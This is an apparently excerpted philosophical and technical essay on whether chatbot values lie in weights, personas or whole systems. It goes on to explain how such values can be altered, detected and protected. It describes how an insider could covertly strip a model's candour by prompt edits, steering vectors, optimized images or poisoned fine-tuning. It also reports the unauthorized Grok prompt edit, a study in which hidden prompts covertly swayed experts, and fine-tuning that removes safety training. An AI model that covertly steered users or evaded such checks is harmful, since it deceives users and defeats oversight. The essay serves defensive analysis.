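Daniel Dennett's intentional stance supports the first step. Taking this stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks that if this works better than reasoning from the thing's physics or design, the thing has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots and compares them with Wilson, the volleyball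 that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will criticize a plan can find out by asking it, whereas two castaways who made separate guesses about Wilson's mood could not find out who was right.

Keeling and Street locate the character's mind in the conversation between the user and one or more models, so the mind can survive a change of model partway through. Chalmers similarly identifies the conversation partner with a thread, the series of model instances that process one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though many computers may maintain it.

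Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model receives only the transcript and must compute its own attention keys and values. Researchers have found that Claude can represent a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it, and a replacement model might choose a different word. Similarly, if one model was leading up to a warning, its replacement might never give it. But a disposition to give warnings could survive the switch if both models respond to the prompt in the same way.

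Murray Shanahan is more cautious about this way of talking. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) he accepts that it is natural to say a phone "thinks" we are in the car park, but warns that chatbots make it easy to forget how differently they work from people. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he notes that a simple chatbot cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water, and that talk of belief needs less caution as developers add cameras and the ability to act. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory would also narrow the gap between role play and the real thing. If Shanahan is right, whether a chatbot has values may depend partly on equipment outside the language model.

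#### Otto's notebook and the system prompt

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and Andy Clark had already argued that minds can extend beyond the head. Under their parity principle, if something outside the head does a job that we would call cognitive if it were done inside, it counts as part of the person's cognition. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. They conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he checked.

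Clark and Chalmers require that Otto's notebook be reliably at hand, easy to consult and trusted by him. A system prompt meets these conditions fairly well, since the model can attend to it at every token and has been trained to act on it. They also suggest, more tentatively, that Otto must have accepted the information at some point. A chatbot need not have accepted its prompt, because the operator writes it and can replace it at any time.

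Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can affect a cognitive process without being part of it. Robert Rupert points out that notebooks lack many detailed features of human memory, and he prefers to call them tools that a mind uses. By analogy, the system prompt would be a tool or an input, and the values would belong to whatever responds to it.

The line between inside and outside is less clear in a transformer, because the model converts the prompt into attention keys and values of the same kind as those for its own words. It does the same with everything the user types, so if being in the context were enough, a user's plea for encouragement would become one of the chatbot's values as soon as he sent it. Clark and Chalmers's condition of trust partly solves this by making the boundary of the system a matter of degree. The system prompt counts as part of the system to the extent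 that the model treats it as standing guidance, and a user's plea usually counts less.

### Comparing the answers on the candid chatbot

The table applies the three answers to the instruction about flawed plans.

| Case | Weights answer | Persona answer | Whole-system answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, with a prompt for candour and then one for flattery | The values are the same, and compliance is the main one. | There are two characters, or one character in two roles. | There are two systems with different values. |
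| One prompt on two sets of weights, with different replies in a hard case | The weights contain different values. | The models select different characters, or one performs the character badly. | There are two systems with different values. |
| The operator deletes the prompt and the candour disappears. | The chatbot never had candour as a value. | The default character returns. | The system had the value and has lost it. |
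| The operator deletes the prompt from a distilled model, which stays candid. | Training put the value into the weights. | Training made the candid character the default. | The system still has the value. |

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Everyone can accept that the prompted chatbot was candid on Monday, that the operator deleted the prompt that night, and that the chatbot flattered people on Tuesday. No experiment could show whether the chatbot lost a value or never had one, because both descriptions predict the same replies.

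Prompting the distilled chatbot for flattery may hide its disposition to be candid or end it. The prompt could work like thick packing around a glass, which is still fragile although it will not break if we drop it. But Jennifer McKitrick has argued that a key can lose its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same, and the prompt could end the chatbot's disposition in a similar way. If the candour returns as soon as the stakes rise, the prompt seems more like the packing.

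The three answers lead to different predictions about untested cases. If the weights matter most, the candid and flattering versions should behave alike wherever the prompts give no instructions, including the point at which they refuse to go along with a dangerous plan. If the persona matters most, traits should occur together, so the flattering version might also praise bad poems and distort the truth about itself. If the whole system matters most, changes to the software should be able to alter behavior even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. For example, the protection in The Safety Reminder disappears if someone disables the classifier that triggers it.

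*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a test close to the first row of the table, in which characters ran on identical systems and differed only in their persona descriptions. The characters were equally accurate on facts, but their tone and humour varied widely. They gave the same core advice with different additions, and one offered to drop its act if the user's problem was real. This suggests that the shared weights supply much of the substance and the persona adjusts the delivery.

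However, the persona also affected how complete the answers were, and completeness matters more for candour than accuracy does. A chatbot can leave out the odds and so flatter the lottery player without saying anything false.

### Having a value and following an instruction

To judge whether a prompted chatbot has a value or is only following orders, we can check whether it keeps to the value across contexts, resists contrary instructions and gives coherent reasons. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists similar criteria for beliefs. An internal state counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, occurs across subjects and guides behaviour. The last three criteria also apply to values, but accuracy does not, because a rule of conduct is not true or false in the way a belief is.

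A developer could test stability by adapting a method from economics. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues infer a model's preferences from its choices, then test how reworded problems, personas and changes to the model's activations affect those preferences. To test candour, the developer would have the model choose between serving a user's interests and pleasing him in the moment. How strongly the model favours candour should stay about the same whether the user is buying lottery tickets or planning a climb.

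Resistance is harder to interpret. A prompted chatbot may hold out against a user's pleas only because it ranks the operator above the user. It is more informative to reverse the operator's instruction. Let $L_c$ be the log odds of a warning when the operator asks for candour, and $L_f$ the log odds when the operator asks for flattery. If the two instructions are equally forceful and their effects add in log odds, then

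$$\text{own leaning}=\frac{L_c+L_f}{2},\qquad \text{pull of the instruction}=\frac{L_c-L_f}{2}$$

Suppose one chatbot warns people 90% of the time under the first instruction and 10% under the second. Its log odds are 2.2 and −2.2, so it has no leaning of its own, and only the instruction moves it away from even odds. Another chatbot warns them 98% and 50% of the time. Its instruction has a pull of about 1.9, nearly as strong as in the first chatbot, but it also has a leaning of 1.9 towards candour. A developer who tested only the first instruction, which asks for candour, would find that the two chatbots warn people almost equally often.

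Requiring complete resistance would be too strict. A doctor who values candour may still leave it to a specialist to tell a patient the diagnosis when the hospital's rules require it.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether chatbots' replies are actions done for a reason, as we would assume of a person's replies. A chatbot's stated reason is weak evidence, because training can teach it to produce a good explanation for almost anything. We can learn more by changing the facts. If the chatbot warns a lottery player because he could lose his savings, the warning should disappear when he explains that he is spending two pounds on a joke present, whereas a chatbot that has only learned to object to lottery tickets will still warn him.

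Following an instruction can itself express a value. Suppose a new employee tells customers about flaws in their plans because company policy requires it. If she would follow any policy, she is showing respect for the company's authority, not candour. But if she would refuse a policy of misleading customers, she follows this one partly because she values candour. A prompted chatbot can be like either employee, and reversing the instruction helps to show which. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe chatbots as generally helpful, honest and harmless, with further goals that come from the prompt. If so, prompted candour could express honesty as well as obedience. Han and colleagues found a direction for compliance in prompted value vectors, which suggests that obedience accounts for at least some of the candour.

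Removing the instruction through distillation does not by itself turn compliance into a value. The distilled chatbot learned from the replies of a model that was following a rule, so it too might warn the man with the two-pound joke present. If it did, the training would have preserved the rule without the concern for people's plans that was the reason for it.

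## Protecting values that can be changed through several routes

A developer can protect a chatbot's candour without first deciding whether it belongs to the weights, the persona or the whole system. In practice, it matters more who can change the candour, who would notice, and how hard the change would be to reverse.

| Route | Who can write to it | Who can inspect it | How long a change lasts | Whom it reaches | How to reverse it |
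|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff of the developer or operator | Anyone with access to the file, or everyone if the company publishes it | Until someone edits the file again | Every user of the product | Restore the old text |
| Soft prompt | Staff who can feed vectors to the model | The same staff, though the vectors mean little to a reader | Until someone replaces the vectors | Every user of the product | Restore the old vectors |
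| Optimized image | Any user who can upload pictures | Anyone who sees the picture, though it may look ordinary | While the picture stays in the context | Usually one conversation | Start a new conversation |
| Activation steering | Engineers who run the model | The same engineers | Until someone switches it off | Every conversation on the altered servers | Switch it off |
| Weight change | Training staff, operators with access to fine-tuning, and anyone who has downloaded the weights | Anyone who holds the weights, though the numbers are hard to interpret | Until someone replaces the weights | Every product that uses the altered version | Reload a saved copy |

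Users can normally affect only their own conversations. An employee who edits the system prompt can affect every user of a product within minutes. Changing the weights takes more skill and computing power, but the change can spread to many products. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Removing the candour by each route

Suppose an employee wants the chatbot to stop warning people about lottery tickets. The simplest way is to replace "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" with "encourage users in their plans" in its prompt. Requiring a colleague to approve every edit should stop him. If he bypasses that requirement, a program that compares the running prompt with the approved text will catch the change.

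The same comparison works for a soft prompt, because the program only has to check that the numbers match. But if he submits new vectors for approval, his colleague has to test them instead of reading them.

He could also subtract a steering vector for candour while the model runs, which leaves the prompt and the stored weights unchanged. The company can detect this by sending the same test messages to the live service and to a trusted copy, then comparing their next-token probabilities. Rounding causes small differences between machines, but steering that suppresses warnings should cause much larger ones.

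If someone swaps the model's weights, a check of the file will reveal it. That check is useless if they instead slip flattering conversations into the data for the next approved training run, because everyone expects the new weights to differ from the old ones. The company also needs to record where its training data came from and test the new version for candour before release.

Finally, he could upload an image optimized to suppress warnings. All the files would be intact, and the live service would match the trusted copy on every test message, because the test messages don't include the image. The company would have to examine real conversations, for example with a second model that looks for missing warnings.

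Testing for candour can catch a change by any route, but only if the tests include the right cases.

### The edit to Grok's prompt

The simplest of these changes is an edit to the prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. People who asked the bot about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had changed its name received replies about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

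Users noticed the same day, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the replies. xAI explained the cause within about two days. It said that the edit had circumvented its review process, and it announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.
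- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to problems that automated systems miss.

xAI already had a review process, so what mattered was whether the new checks would be harder to bypass. The company had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change once before. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Monitoring can limit the damage when review fails, but the May edit was unusually easy to spot because the replies were unrelated to the questions. If a chatbot stopped mentioning flaws in plans, the change would be harder to spot because its replies would still be on topic. Asking the chatbot about its instructions would not reliably reveal the change either. When CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the claims, the reply was that they had not.

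### A hidden leaning that experts followed

A subtler prompt can change what people decide without their noticing. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each used the coding agent Claude Code to statistically estimate the benefits of an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. During the analysis, they made four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as whether to give every farm equal weight.

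According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for that option, and also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, adds that the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched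 in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the prompt influenced the choices. The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The prediction from coin flips came from an exploratory analysis, and the leaning assigned to the agent on the recommendation itself had a 17-percentage-point effect that was not statistically significant. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The analysts had no stake in the cooperative and may have known little about farming, so they may have deferred more readily than they would in their own work.

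The agent's honesty did not prevent any of this. A chatbot could point out real flaws in every plan its operator dislikes and criticize the rest less. Each warning would be accurate, so checking replies individually would reveal nothing wrong. The researchers could measure the influence because they had assigned opposite leanings to different people. A company that gave every user the same leaning would make this comparison impossible, unless it also kept some conversations on an earlier version.

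### What a published prompt leaves out

Reading the hidden prompt in Anthropic's experiment would have revealed the leaning. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that inspecting a company's system prompt could become a powerful compliance check, because it would show which of its professed values the company really gives its agents. She adds that developers can train such leanings into a model, which makes them much harder to see.

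Suppose two companies publish the same system prompt, including the sentence about flawed plans. One company's model keeps following that sentence when users object, and the other's stops. Readers of the prompts could not tell which model would do this, because the difference is in the weights. The weights may also contain a trait that no published sentence mentions, such as a habit of recommending the developer's own products. Even tests under the published prompt can miss such a trait if it appears only in other contexts.

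Readers of a published file also have to trust that it is the one in use. A company can let an outside auditor compare the two, but the auditor would also have to check for soft prompts and steering. Auditors need other methods to look for values in the weights themselves. Because a model can behave well in tests for bad reasons, Anthropic has trained a model with a hidden objective to find out whether auditors could uncover it.

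### Training a model to rank its instructions

A prompt for candour is useful only if the model gives it priority over a user's request for praise. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's context, and developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's later version, which ranks the model provider's system message first, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message, and text from tools such as search engines.

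Formally, the model starts with the set $B_0$ of all possible replies and works down the ranking. If $C_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy the next instruction, then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer asks for candour, and a user with a flawed plan asks for a reply in French that doesn't criticize it. The model should reply in French, because it can do so and still be candid, but it should ignore the request not to criticize the plan, because a candid reply would have to mention the flaws.

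Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple rules that a program could check, such as a ban on revealing a password. Another model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break each rule, and kept revising them as training went on. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not do well by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, the average rate at which the model followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between a developer and a user, the case closest to the candour example, it rose from 83% to 95%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell modestly, from 71% to 66%, as did a measure of user preference, from 0.46 to 0.40.

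*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a more targeted training method, FocalLoRA, which selects the attention heads that respond to conflicting instructions and trains LoRA corrections for them.

After all this training, how much authority a prompt has depends on the weights. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions about things like format and tone, one in the system prompt and one from the user. Every model followed such instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict, but when they did, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Three models followed the system prompt less often than they followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions in a single user message.

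The researchers could also predict, before Llama wrote anything, which side of a conflict it would follow, using its residual stream. On four of the conflicts, steering raised how often Llama followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. So an engineer who can alter activations can change how strongly a system prompt affects the model without editing the prompt.

#### How well models keep to the ranking

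In IHEval, a benchmark that Zhihan Zhang and others published in 2025, the best open-weight model resolved conflicts between instructions correctly only 48% of the time. More recent models do much better, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. The table shows how often a model followed the higher-ranked instruction, as a percentage averaged over types of rule.

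| Model | System prompt against user | User against text from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Newer models have since replaced several of these models. For candour, compliance with each type of rule matters as much as average compliance. Models followed system rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. But when the system prompt required certain details and the user asked to leave them out, models included the details only 68.7% of the time. A user who asks a chatbot not to mention the odds of winning the lottery is making a similar request.

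Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with system prompts from 78.3% to 93.2%. A developer could therefore make the candour prompt harder to override by adding that it still applies when users object.

Rankings with many levels remain difficult for models. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of priority in one message, and they passed only about 40% of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since a model that broke one instruction failed the whole task. In one half of the benchmark, a task had about 13 instructions to satisfy on average, and a model that independently satisfied each one 93% of the time would pass only 39% of such tasks. Changing only how the prompt marked the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4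 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, which is more worrying than the low pass rate.

A perfect instruction hierarchy would not have helped in the Grok case, because the unauthorized text was in a system prompt that the model was supposed to obey. Better training on the hierarchy would have made the model follow that text more faithfully. A hierarchy protects a system prompt whether it promotes flattery or candour. To resist a bad system prompt, a model needs values in its weights that limit which operator instructions it will follow.

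### Keeping activations in the usual range

Some protection can act on the model's internal state, whatever route disturbed it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations as they played different roles, then calculated the difference between the average activations for the ordinary assistant and those for the other roles. They call the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its assistant persona.

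In simulated conversations, models moved away from the assistant end without anyone attacking them. They stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but drifted when the conversation turned to emotional problems or the model's own nature. Harmful replies were more common further from the assistant end (correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). A user who has quit his job and begs for encouragement might therefore weaken the persona that should warn him.

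Activation capping prevents the model from moving too far. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted position, each capped layer replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-v\,\min(v\cdot h-\tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the position $v\cdot h$ is 2, the formula adds $3v$, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. Ordinary steering would push the activations in both cases, and Anthropic warns that constant steering could reduce a model's abilities.

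Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the assistant's average position and capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Across 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful replies, capping reduced such replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In a separate conversation, Qwen began to encourage a simulated user's delusions about awakening an AI, but with capping it responded with appropriate caution.

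After a 60% reduction, a model that had complied with 80% of such prompts would still comply with 32%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from the same kinds of test, so the method may work less well elsewhere. They did not measure whether capping spoils role play that users legitimately want.

The axis also measures how assistant-like a model is, not how candid, so a flattering assistant could stay at the assistant end without ever triggering the cap. A developer could try capping along a direction for candour, but would first have to find a direction that reliably controls it. And capping is part of the software that runs the model, so an employee who can install a steering vector can probably switch the cap off.

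### Weights that other people can retrain

A company can detect swapped weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weight file that changes if any number in the file changes. It stores the hash of the approved version and compares it with the hash of the file whenever a server loads the model. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. Both methods can confirm that the weights are the approved ones, but not that a model with those weights is candid. The check must also cover any separate LoRA files, because a server can load one that removes candour while leaving the original weight file unchanged.

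Authorized changes can also erode a value. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples largely removed its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened models' safety training too, though less. Fine-tuning trains a model only on the answers in the new data, so the objective does not preserve behaviour that the data does not cover. An operator who fine-tunes a candid chatbot to sell holidays should therefore include examples of candour in the data and test for candour again afterwards.

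If the weights are downloadable, the developer cannot enforce either precaution. Researchers have tried to make such weights tamper-resistant, so that fine-tuning cannot easily undo their safeguards. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and others simulated fine-tuning attempts during training and adjusted the weights to withstand them. Qi and others later found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat this kind of protection.

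Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has worked better. Kyle O'Brien and others reported in 2025 that models trained without certain biological texts resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Modular pretraining relies on a similar idea. But these methods withhold knowledge, and a model needs no rare knowledge to flatter, so they are poorly suited to preserving a disposition such as candour. Developers have no established way to stop someone who has downloaded a candid model from making it flatter people.

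### Installing a value more than once

Since every route has weaknesses, a developer might ask for candour in the prompt and also train it into the weights. If each protection fails in 10% of conversations and the failures are independent, both fail in only 1%. But if 5% of conversations contain a plea that defeats both, the chatbot won't be candid in at least 5% of them. The failures can't be fully independent, because the prompt works through the weights. Fine-tuning that weakens obedience to system prompts could remove both protections.

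A backup can also hide a failure. If training for candour has worn off, the prompt may keep the chatbot candid until someone deletes that prompt. The developer should therefore test the chatbot with and without the prompt, which also reveals any lack of context invariance. It should also test the chatbot with a prompt that asks for flattery, after a round of ordinary fine-tuning, and with any steering or images the product allows. As *Persona Non Grata* showed, results from one route cannot replace tests of another. Testing every combination is expensive, so it makes sense to begin with the routes that many people can use or that reach many users.

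The main objection to installing a value redundantly is that it makes the value harder to correct. Suppose the company learns that its chatbot's blunt warnings are distressing people who have already acted on a bad plan and cannot undo it. The company can soften the warnings in minutes if the candour comes only from the prompt. But if the candour is also in the weights, a new prompt may only partly work, and retraining takes longer. The risk is greater with a model that acts to protect its own values, which is one reason Claude's constitution includes an instruction not to undermine human oversight.

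Developers can protect a value partly by controlling who can change it, instead of making the value itself resistant to change. Signatures and reviews stop an unauthorized employee but let authorized staff correct a mistake as easily as before. Tamper-resistant training hinders everyone, including the developer, unless the developer keeps an earlier copy of the weights.

But access controls can fail, as xAI's review process did, and then only the model's own resistance protects users from a bad prompt. The developer has to decide which mistake would be worse, and the answer may vary between parts of a value. A company could train in a general commitment not to mislead people, which it is unlikely to regret, and let the prompt set how bluntly the chatbot delivers bad news.
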